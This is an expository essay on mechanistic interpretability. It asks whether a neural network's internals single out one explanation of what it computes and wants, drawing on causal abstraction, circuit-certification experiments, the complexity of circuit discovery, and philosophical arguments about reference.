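# Whether a neural network's internals fix one explanation of what it computes and wants

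## What behavior leaves open, and what an explanation of a network's internals consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets so that the network does well at some task. The designers choose the procedure, but nobody writes down what the network learns from it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computations inside a trained network and relating them to its behavior. They do this partly because behavior is a poor guide to what produces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Many researchers hope that studying the internals will also reveal what an AI system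 believes and what it is trying to achieve. That hope assumes that the internals support one account and rule out the rest, which is disputed.

### Goals and ways of choosing

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same choice between left and right, and always goes left. The obvious explanation is that it wants to go left and chooses well. But it may want to go right and always choose badly, or it may want nothing and go left out of habit. All three explanations predict every move the agent makes, so watching it for longer can't show which is correct.

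Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a formal version of this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents the agent's goals by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. All the agent's skill and biases are part of the planner. An observer sees only the agent's policy, π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with what the observer sees if p(R) = π.

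For every policy and every reward function, they proved, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and return π regardless. The accounts of the always-left agent then look like this:

- R gives 1 to left and 0 to right, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward.
- R gives −1 to left and 0 to right, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward.
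- R gives 0 to everything, and the planner returns "left" whatever the reward function is.

The theorem already grants the observer perfect knowledge of the policy, so more observation has nothing to add.

When different preferences fit an agent's behavior equally well, the choice between them matters to anyone who intends to act on them. A helper who decides that the agent wants to go left will clear the path to the left, which is the wrong thing to do if the agent wanted to go right. Physical theories are different in this respect. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on the result, grants that if two physical theories make exactly the same predictions forever, a physicist can use either one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do. A helper's regret is the gap between the value it achieves and the best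 value achievable. For any policy the helper adopts, there is a reward function, still compatible with everything observed, on which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

Giving simpler hypotheses more credence does not justify dismissing the perverse accounts either. One measure of an object's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. By this measure, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy π, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces π. But a program that outputs π needs only a few more lines to output a degenerate pair, such as a planner that returns π whatever the reward, or a reward of 1 for whatever π does with a planner that maximizes reward. The degenerate pairs therefore lie within a small constant of the minimum complexity. Reversing the sign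 of both planner and reward also takes only a short instruction, so for any sensible account of an agent there is another of about the same complexity that gives it the opposite goal.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the favored pair short. The result holds for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. Second, the claim that a sensible account of a human being is *more* complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, which the paper supports with qualitative arguments about how detailed and contingent human biases are. The sign reversal does not depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can read one another because they share "normative assumptions" about which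 goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational choice, and that people did not get these assumptions from observation alone.

So far, the observer has seen only the agent's behavior. Evidence from inside the agent could confirm or eliminate the habit account, because a network that computes a score for each option and compares the two differs internally from one that returns "left" without comparing anything. The other two accounts are harder to separate. If the network computes two numbers and takes the option with the lower one, the numbers could be values, in which case it is choosing badly, or costs, in which case it is choosing well. Nothing in the network labels them as either.

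### What a researcher can see

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that an experimenter can record every number in a network at every moment of training, and attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity, not opacity. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) adds that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we can write out its arithmetic. But knowing the arithmetic doesn't give us understanding. Unlike with a brain or an economy, any remaining disagreement about what a network computes cannot come from an inability to measure its parts.

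The basic quantities are weights and activations. The weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input, treated as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads from a shared vector and adds its output to it, so the activation at any depth is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

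Early work tried to interpret the entries of the vector one at a time. This often fails because a single entry (a "neuron") tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a paper on how the language model Llama adds numbers, states that activation vectors in general often lack interpretable dimensions in their standard coordinates. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed vector φ in activation space, and the projection of an activation h onto it, φᵀh, measures how far h extends in that direction. If this number is high when a model is about to refuse a request, and adding φ to the activation makes the model refuse, then φ is a candidate for the model's representation of refusal. However, Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal need not be the model's only or complete representation of it.

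A feature is a property that researchers take a network to represent, and they usually identify it with a direction or a region in activation space. Under the survey's definition, activity along the direction must predict the presence of the concept and must causally affect how the concept shows up in behavior. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that people use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the thing inside the model the vehicle of the representation and the thing it represents the content. The distinction matters here because two analysts may agree on the direction and still disagree about what it represents. A decomposition is any way of dividing activations or weights into parts that are then given meanings,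 and the most common kind is a set of feature directions.

Features describe what is in an activation. Researchers use circuits to describe how the network gets from one activation to the next. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a given behavior. Formally, it is a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes may be neurons, whole layers, attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) or features. A common test is to run the circuit without the rest of the network and compare its outputs with the full model's. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

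Zero error is good evidence that the circuit suffices for the behavior on those inputs. It is weaker evidence that the network produces the behavior through that circuit, because redundant pathways elsewhere may produce it too. A circuit is also at most half of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues distinguish the "where", a part of the network, from the "what", an algorithm that the part carries out, and connect the two with a mapping.

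### Testing an algorithm against a network

The most developed account of that connection is causal abstraction, in which an algorithm's variables map onto a network's states so that interventions on either have matching effects. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first adds a and b, then adds c. Correct answers cannot test this, because every order of addition gives the same total.

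An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's state on one input, the base, with the state of the same part on another input, the source, to see how the output changes. If the base is (1,2,3) and the source is (4,5,6), the algorithm's variable a+b equals 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the 3 with the 9 and leaving c alone changes the algorithm's output from 6 to 9+3=12. To do the same to the network, a researcher picks a location that should hold a+b, perhaps a group of neurons in the second layer. The researcher runs the network on the source, copies the activation at that location, and pastes it into the same location while running the network on the base. If the network outputs 12, it agrees with the algorithm on this intervention.

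A single match is weak evidence, and this one is weaker than it seems because each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. Replacing any two base numbers with their source counterparts therefore raises the total by 6. A network that adds b and c first, and holds b+c at the chosen location, would also return 12. With a less regular source, such as (4,6,9), different orders of addition would give different totals.

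| What the swapped location holds | Output, source (4,5,6) | Output, source (4,6,9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a+b | 12 | 13 |
| b+c | 12 | 16 |
| a+c | 12 | 15 |
| a+b+c | 15 | 19 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trains GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then compares algorithms that might explain how it does so. In one, nothing has been added yet. Three others each add a different pair first, and in the last the whole sum is complete. The paper scores each algorithm at each layer.

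The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches what the proposed algorithm predicts. With three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs of base and source. If 930,000 of the swaps produce the predicted output, the IIA is 0.93. If all of them do, and the same holds for the location that carries c, then (a+b)+c is a causal abstraction of the network. In a large model, researchers can't run every pair, so they estimate IIA from a sample. When base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. IIA therefore adds to a behavioral test only the cases in which base and source differ.

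The general definition needs two translations. An alignment map, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A companion map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Write N for the network and A for the algorithm, with a subscript for an intervention. Then A is an abstraction of N if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(N_i) = A_ω(i).

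Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The comparison leaves out parts of the network that correspond to no variable in the algorithm.

The alignment map may send many different activations to the same value, so it can do computation that the network has not yet done. In the addition example, suppose a location holds a and b separately, before the network has added them. Swapping its contents gives 12 with the first source and 13 with the second, as if it held the sum, because the map can add a and b. The network therefore satisfies the definition. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to swap a alone, which requires a finer-grained algorithm and location.

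A location can also be a set of directions in the activations rather than a group of neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses a method that learns a small set of directions and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them. The method keeps the network frozen and adjusts the directions until the output after each swap agrees with the algorithm. This training optimizes a quantity closely related to the score later used as evidence, which is a reason to compute the score on pairs of inputs not used in training.

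### One explanation or several

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always give different distributions of observations, so that P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) only when θ₁ = θ₂. Suppose an instrument reports α+β plus random noise. A million readings will determine the sum precisely, but no number of readings will distinguish α=2, β=5 from α=3, β=4. Assuming that α and β are equal would determine both. Identifiability therefore depends on the model and its assumptions, not on the amount of data. The always-left agent poses the same kind of problem, with planner and reward in place of α and β.

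Méloux and colleagues applied the term to interpretability. They call an explanation of a network identifiable if only one candidate is valid under fixed standards of validity. They count two explanations as incompatible when both have the same explanatory goal and way of simplifying, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Fixing the goal and the simplification rules out superficial disagreements, such as one between a coarse and a detailed account of the same process. Using this definition, they enumerated the rival explanations of tiny networks that compute exclusive-or. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, cautions that the borrowed term is so far only an analogy, because nobody has yet framed interpretability as an explicit problem of statistical inference. *Causality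 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a more modest use of the term, which is to ask whether different methods arrive at equivalent features without assuming that a true set of features lies behind the data.

Two explanations that fit the same network sometimes differ only in notation. Doubling every reward doesn't change an agent's preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann set that ambiguity aside as harmless. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example from inside a model, where two variables hold their inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating the axes back turns the same computation into a plain sum. When such a one-to-one translation connects two explanations, researchers can agree to count them as one, and "identifiable" then means identifiable up to such translations.

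Often the problem is missing evidence. The result of the swap with source (4,5,6) fit both a+b and b+c, and the swap with (4,6,9) distinguished them. Barez and colleagues recount a longer example from small networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for these networks in 2023. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. Each explanation had seemed well supported when it appeared.

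More evidence of the same kind does not always settle which explanation is correct. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes estimation error, the scatter in results across datasets and random seeds, from non-identifiability, which no amount of data removes and which calls for stricter criteria or new kinds of intervention. It also describes overdetermination, where a network contains several pathways that can each produce the behavior on their own. In that case, two rival circuits may both be real, and it is a mistake to look for a single one.

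Indeterminacy is a stronger claim than non-identifiability. It means that no fact makes one of several rival interpretations correct. Non-identifiability is always relative to some kind of evidence and some set of criteria, so it does not imply indeterminacy. Behavior does not identify the goal of the always-left agent, for example, but the agent may still have a definite goal. Similarly, if two explanations pass every test that researchers now apply to a network's internals, a fact may still make one of them correct. Quine, Davidson and Lewis debated this distinction over the interpretation of human speakers. When a result shows that several explanations fit a network, it may mean that the evidence and criteria used cannot pick out the correct one, or that no fact makes any one of them correct.

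On the epistemic reading, several explanations fit a network because evidence is missing or the criteria for a good explanation are too weak. One of them is correct, even if nobody can yet say which.

On the metaphysical reading, several explanations fit because no fact about the network singles out one of them. Further measurement may rule some out, but it will not narrow them to one.

A person can hold different readings at different levels. For instance, they might think there is a fact about which circuit moves the agent left, but no fact about whether the agent wants to go there.

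## The view that one mechanism is correct and better evidence will find it

Two machines can add three digits in different ways. One looks up the answer in a stored table of all 1,000 totals. The other adds the first two digits and then adds the third. Both give the same answer to every question, so their answers cannot show which machine is which. An engineer can tell them apart by changing their internals. Altering one total in the table changes one answer. The second machine computes a partial sum, which the table lacks, and raising that sum by one raises the answer by one whatever the third digit is.

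On the epistemic reading, neural networks are like these machines. Each machine already worked in one particular way before anyone opened it, and its behavior didn't reveal which way only because behavior was the wrong kind of evidence. Likewise, if two explanations of a network's internals fit the evidence equally well today, no one has yet run the experiment that would distinguish them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, develop this view for neural networks. They hold that each network has only one "ur-explanation", their term for the ideal account of its behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.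 A program that adds digits is behaviorally but not explanatorily faithful to a lookup table of the same sums.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a network to contain such a structure because of how it is trained. The training data reflect regularities in the world, and a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of them. Networks trained on randomized data may memorize the answers and never generalize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some real networks also memorize answers or rely on bundles of faulty heuristics, so an ur-explanation need not be elegant.

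Neuroscientists have settled disputes of this kind with much worse access to brains than researchers have to neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the motor cortex of mice. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. Recordings of the undisturbed brain fit three explanations. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. Two interventions distinguished between these explanations. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggested that either hemisphere can sustain the plan and restore it in the other.

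### What finite experiments can establish

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most precise support for the epistemic reading in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They work out which claims about a mechanism an experiment can settle and how many trials it needs. They consider claims that some quantity exceeds a threshold, such as "this circuit succeeds more than 90% of the time". The information distance, D*, measures how hard it is to tell the actual mechanism from the nearest possible mechanism that would make the claim false.

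Write θ for the actual mechanism and θ′ for one that falsifies the claim. The experimenter has several possible actions, each of which sets the system's state, lets it run and records something. Action a takes up a share w_a of the trials, and P^a is the probability distribution of its outcomes. Then

D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ_a w_a · KL(P^a_θ ‖ P^a_θ′) ].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one trial raises the log odds of θ over θ′ when θ is the truth. So D* is the evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to exclude, when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which takes in mechanisms on the border of the falsifying set.)

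Let α be the highest acceptable probability of asserting a false claim. If D* is zero, the probability of asserting the claim is at most α under any valid procedure, however long the experiment runs. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to lead to the assertion eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so if D* is 0.03 units of evidence per trial, the experiment takes at least about 100 trials on average. He and colleagues also give a procedure whose average number of trials approaches this bound as α shrinks.

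They apply this to a more extreme version of the two adding machines. One system is a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, and the other is a chain in which signals only move forward. At a particular delay between input and output, the two have identical input–output probabilities. But the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, which one theory of consciousness identifies with consciousness, and the chain has none. For behavioral experiments at that delay D* is zero, so no number of trials can distinguish the two systems. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

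Partial access can fail in the same way. When one of the four units is not recorded, systems can produce identical one-step recordings even though their integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits. In a related family of networks with several hidden units, even recordings of unlimited length don't resolve the ambiguity, but setting one hidden unit by hand does, as the epistemic reading predicts.

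He and colleagues also studied circuits in 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find each network's circuit, they ran interchange interventions on every set of hidden units and looked for the smallest set that made the output follow the source input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

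Language models show the same variety. The next experiment used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John visit a store, John hands somebody a drink, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". The table covers GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that share a training recipe and differ only in random seed. It lists the success rates of the best pair and the best trio of attention heads, and the number of heads needed to exceed each of two thresholds.

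| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair | Best trio | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

In each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passes the 0.9 threshold. At that threshold, each model has only one smallest sufficient set of heads.

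The table also shows that the number of interventions needed to certify a claim depends on how far it clears the threshold. Halving that margin roughly quadruples the number. The best pair in the seed 21 model clears 0.9 by six percentage points, and the bound is about 106 interventions. GPT-2 small's best trio clears it by half a point, and the bound is about 19,000. The actual certificates took a median of 528 and about 94,000 interventions, respectively.

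He and colleagues audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they registered claims of the form "some set of at most k heads passes this threshold" and predicted how many interventions the audit would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The three failures all involved a threshold of 0.98 in the smallest model. The sets they tested most had success rates between 98.04% and 98.10%, too close to the threshold to resolve within the budget of 200,000 interventions.

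Some apparent disagreements about circuits may be sampling error. Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and base their conclusion directly on that estimate. With 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point were still asserted 38% of the time.

### What the certificates take as given

In three of the six models in the table, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 adds a head to the circuit, although the model has not changed. A defender of the epistemic reading can accept this, because the success rates are facts about the model, and a researcher who reports the best rate for each circuit size does not need to pick a threshold.

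The choice of components is a more serious problem. The circuit audits treat attention heads as the units. He et al. point out that their certificates require only a stream of successes and failures for each candidate, so they work equally well for learned subspaces or sparse features. Two researchers who divide the same model differently can therefore each obtain a valid certificate, one showing, say, that two heads suffice and the other that five features suffice. These results don't contradict each other, and neither shows whether heads or features are the right units.

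The same goes for the variable. In the sentence task, the two prompts differ only in which name is repeated. A successful swap shows that the heads carry information that distinguishes the prompts. That information could be the identity of the repeated name or its position in the sentence. Researchers could tell which by using prompts that vary the two separately, but only if they have thought of both possibilities.

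So the certificates settle claims within a decomposition but do not determine which decomposition is correct. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a parallel point about models of natural phenomena. It finds that standard measures of reliability and faithfulness give the same results for a model that matches the structure of a phenomenon and one that does not, because neither measure takes that structure as an input. Structure has to come from the training data, the architecture or the interpretation of the output.

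Explanatory faithfulness doesn't avoid the problem either. To compare an explanation's steps with a network's, a researcher must first decide what counts as a step. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which builds on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, states that explanatory faithfulness requires decomposing the model into meaningful components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, including how much precision the interpreter wants. This is compatible with a single ur-explanation if different interpreters are simplifying the same thing, but not if they start from units that only partly overlap.

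### What could make one decomposition privileged

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", but concedes that it is still unclear what features are. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, researchers use the word "feature" for neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit, and this reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

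Rival decompositions at the same level are a problem for the epistemic reading, but differences of level alone are not. As Williams and colleagues note, biologists describe a neuron's firing at one level and the ion channels that produce it at another, and both descriptions are correct. Philosophers have offered several grounds for preferring one rival decomposition to another.

David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more natural than others. Any collection of things corresponds to some property, but only a few properties make the things that share them really resemble each other and account for what those things can do. The standard example of an unnatural property is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that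 date fits "green" and "grue" equally well, but "green" is the more natural property. Some candidate explanations of a network are like "grue", such as "it computes the sum of the first two digits on the inputs tested so far, and the sum of the last two on all others". A preference for natural properties rules out this explanation, even though it fits every test so far.

The implications of naturalness for neurons and directions are less clear. Lewis counts the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, as perfectly natural, and other properties as less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Neurons and directions are both far removed from the physics of the chip. If definitions start from neurons instead, a single neuron is more natural than any direction that combines hundreds of them, although single neurons are often hard to interpret. If they start from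 learned directions, the order reverses. Armstrong and Mindermann met the same difficulty with program length, which depends on the choice of programming language.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test for whether a pattern is real that doesn't require a list of basic properties. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Certain groups of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and someone who tracks gliders can predict what will happen with far less work than someone who updates every cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly define structure as compressibility.

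For a network, the test has to cover interventions as well as outputs. The 1,000 totals in the lookup table compress into the rule "add the digits", but if an engineer changes an entry, the rule predicts the wrong total for it. A good decomposition would compactly predict what happens under many such changes. This requirement excludes many arbitrary decompositions, but it may leave more than one. One description may be short but make many errors, while another is longer and more accurate. Dennett's account makes patterns objective, but he accepted that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real.

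A structure's role in training might break such ties. Biologists say the heart is for pumping blood, not for making noise, because pumping helped ancestors survive. In the same way, one could prefer the parts of a network that training strengthened because they reduced its errors. This would exclude a direction that correlates with the answer but never affected the output. It would not decide between two descriptions of a part if the features they describe had the same effect on the error throughout training. Training also does not always give a circuit sharp boundaries. In the second half of training in the seed 21 model, the best pair of heads fell from 95.8% to 93.7% and ended at 96.3%, while task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. At a threshold of 0.95, the circuit therefore grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two.

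Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. If a neuron seems to carry a variable, researchers can check whether the variable can still be read from the other neurons in the population. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read task variables after excluding the neurons selective for them. In language models, some algorithms stay much the same across training and model size while the components that carry them out change, which favors explaining the models by their algorithms rather than their components. Agreement between separately trained networks, or between separately trained sparse dictionaries, would be further evidence for a choice of unit. Such tests can show that a unit is a poor choice, but more than one unit may pass them.

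### Finding the circuit may be infeasible

Even when the units and the criterion are fixed, a correct circuit may exist that nobody can find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this for multilayer perceptrons, networks of simple layered units that also form part of every transformer. One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets.

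This problem is NP-complete. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs makes the problem even harder. Limiting the network's depth does not make it easier, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

Algorithms can efficiently find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output on the given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular discovery methods, which delete components one at a time when the effect on behavior is small, mostly find circuits like this. That would explain why methods give different results even if one mechanism is correct.

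These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Showing that a small circuit exists takes only one example, which any search method may supply, so He and colleagues could certify their circuits. Showing that nothing smaller works means excluding every smaller set. In their largest model, which has 784 attention heads, they could establish only that the smallest circuit for the sentence task has between two and seven heads at the 0.9 threshold. Proving that it needs seven would mean excluding more than 300 trillion sets of six heads.

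Uniqueness is harder to establish than size. Adolfi and colleagues show that counting the sufficient circuits in a network is also intractable in general, even when counting only those that would stop being sufficient if any neuron were removed. A researcher who has found one such circuit may have no practical way to learn how many others exist.

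## The view that the indeterminacy moves to the choice of features and mappings

Even if the search succeeded and researchers knew the always-left agent's whole circuit, they could still disagree about whether the numbers it compares are costs or values. Their disagreement would have moved from planners and rewards to what the numbers in the circuit stand for.

Some philosophers and researchers expect this to happen in general. Their argument has three steps:

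1. A state inside a network has a meaning only under a mapping, which pairs the network's states with the values of some variable or property.
2. Several mappings meet every criterion that researchers have stated, such as predicting the outputs and matching the effects of interventions.
3. Any further criterion that would select one of these mappings needs its own justification, which the network does not supply.

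If all this is right, looking inside a network still rules out some explanations, such as that the agent moves left out of habit, but the remaining ambiguity moves to the choice of features and mappings.

### One sum in two coordinate systems

A network with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and output h₁+h₂ can also be described using the variables u = h₁+h₂ and v = h₁−h₂. No information is lost, because h₁ = (u+v)/2 and h₂ = (u−v)/2. In the new coordinates, the output is u, and v has no effect on it.

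The table starts from h₁=3 and h₂=4 and makes one change at a time.

| Intervention | h₁, h₂ | u, v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4 | 7, −1 | 7 |
| Set h₁ to 5, keep h₂ | 5, 4 | 9, 1 | 9 |
| Set h₂ to 6, keep h₁ | 3, 6 | 9, −3 | 9 |
| Set u to 9, keep v | 4, 5 | 9, −1 | 9 |
| Set v to 5, keep u | 6, 1 | 7, 5 | 7 |

Both descriptions predict every output, and each intervention in one has an exact counterpart in the other. They differ in which interventions change only one variable. Setting h₁ alone changes both u and v, and setting v alone changes both units. The output has two causes in the original coordinates but only one in the new coordinates, where the other variable has no effect on it.

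Looking at the rest of the network may not settle which description is better. If one input sets h₁ and another sets h₂, the earlier part of the network gives us a reason to use the original coordinates, but the output depends only on the sum, which is a reason to use the new ones.

Treating the two descriptions as the same explanation in different notation, because a one-to-one translation connects them, would also make it a matter of notation how many causes there are and whether part of the network's state is idle. It would also treat as equivalent some explanations that most people would want to distinguish. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that take two pairs of symbols and output true if the symbols match in both pairs or differ in both, and false otherwise. One circuit checks each pair separately and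 then compares the results. The other checks the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and copies that answer to the output.

No part of the second circuit checks the second pair by itself. But its result for the first pair and its final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so an invertible function turns its states into those of the first circuit. Interventions can be translated too, though less neatly. To imitate fixing the result of the first circuit's check on the first pair, an experimenter has to rewire the second circuit so that its final answer depends only on the second pair. If any translation is allowed, the second circuit counts as running the first circuit's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and attribute the feeling that it does not *really* run that algorithm to ideas about what makes a good explanation.

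### Structure and reference

The argument is much older than interpretability research. In 1927 Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. If four people stand in a ring, each acquainted with only the two beside them, four stones can be given the same structure by defining a relation that holds between exactly the corresponding pairs of stones. Any collection with enough members can be given any structure in this way. So if we learn only that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure, we learn little more than how many members it has.

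The claim that some mapping gives a network's activations the structure of an addition algorithm may be empty for the same reason. Newman thought that a claim about structure was informative only if it concerned a definite relation, specified in advance. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, likewise distinguishes the near-empty reading of Russell from one on which knowing the structure of the relations between objects is far from trivial. Interpretability researchers meet Newman's demand by specifying causation as the relation and testing for it with interventions. In the h₁+h₂ example, two descriptions still pass those tests.

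One could go further and require the relation to be real rather than made up for the purpose. Newman expected anyone who tried this to end up separating "important" relations from "trivial" ones, which is harder to defend. Champagne (2012), in *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, tries to avoid relying on importance by ranking a construction below the theory it was built from. This ranking would favor h₁ and h₂ if researchers started with individual units, but learned directions if they started with those.

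W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about language in *Word and Object* (1960) and *Ontological Relativity* (1968). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language use the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. The word could refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, since anyone who points at one points at the other. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", the answers fit rabbit parts again. A change in one translation can offset a change in another. Similarly, changing the output weights from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0 offsets the change from the original units to the coordinates u and v.

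Quine concluded that no fact determines what the word refers to, a thesis he called the inscrutability of reference and that philosophers still dispute. Nimtz (2005) argues in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that Quine's argument can be answered on its own terms, and tentatively concludes that there are facts about reference.

Hilary Putnam gave a more general version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He paired every object in the world with another, using each once. He then let each name refer to the partner of the thing it normally refers to, and each predicate apply to the partners of the things it normally applies to. Every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam also showed that the words in a sentence can be reinterpreted without changing the possible situations in which the sentence is true. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in situations where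 a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual referents. In all other situations, they refer to kinds of things that are never on one another. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same situations as before, although in the actual world it is about cherries.

Putnam argued that adding a constraint, for example that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat", does not settle what words refer to, because the constraint is just more theory. The word "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other word.

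Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, rejected that answer, and with it the third step of the relocation argument. A causal constraint requires reference to follow the actual causes, not merely that the sentence stating the constraint come out true. If cats cause the use of "cat", the word does not refer to cherries, whatever anyone takes "cause" to mean. A constraint can therefore limit what words refer to even if nobody can justify it to a determined skeptic.

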